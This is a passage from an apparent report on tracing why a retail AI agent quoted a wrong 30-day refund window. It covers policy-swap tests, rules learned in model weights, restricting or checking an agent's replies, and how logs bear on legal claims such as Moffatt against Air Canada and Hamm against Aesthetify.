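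The shop can test whether the policy's wording affected the answer by rerunning the conversation with a changed copy of the policy. If the copy gives guests 60 days and the agent answers "60 days", it is getting the number from the policy. If it still answers "30 days", the number comes from somewhere else, such as its training or its notes on past refunds. The shop should repeat the test several times, but even then the results show how the agent tends to behave and can't prove what happened on 3 March. The test also requires the same version of the model, which an outside provider may have withdrawn.

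If the rule is in the model's weights, the shop has no written sentence to correct. It can search the training data for refunds under the 30-day window and will probably find thousands, but it can't tell which of them produced the answer. To test whether they caused it, the shop would have to train another model without them. It can't rely on asking the agent either, because Liu and colleagues found that a trained agent may apply a rule without being able to state it.

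Steps enforced in code leave the clearest record of a decision, because the code that ran determined the result. But Air Canada, Cursor and Aesthetify all got into trouble over something a chatbot told a customer, so checking tool calls would not have prevented these errors. To get the same control over an agent's words, a company has to restrict what the agent can write, as the debt-collection agent's catalogue of approved sentences does, or check each reply before the customer sees it.

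How much good records would help in court depends on the legal claim. The issue in Moffatt's claim was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and the airline offered no evidence about its chatbot. A company that could produce the policy text, its test results and the log might at least argue that it had been careful. Air Canada also lost a defence based on its contract terms because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them. In Hamm, the judges held Aesthetify liable for its own conduct whether or not it could have foreseen the answers, so a perfect log would probably not have changed the outcome. The company could still have used the log to find out what to fix, which would have been more useful than a filter on one word.
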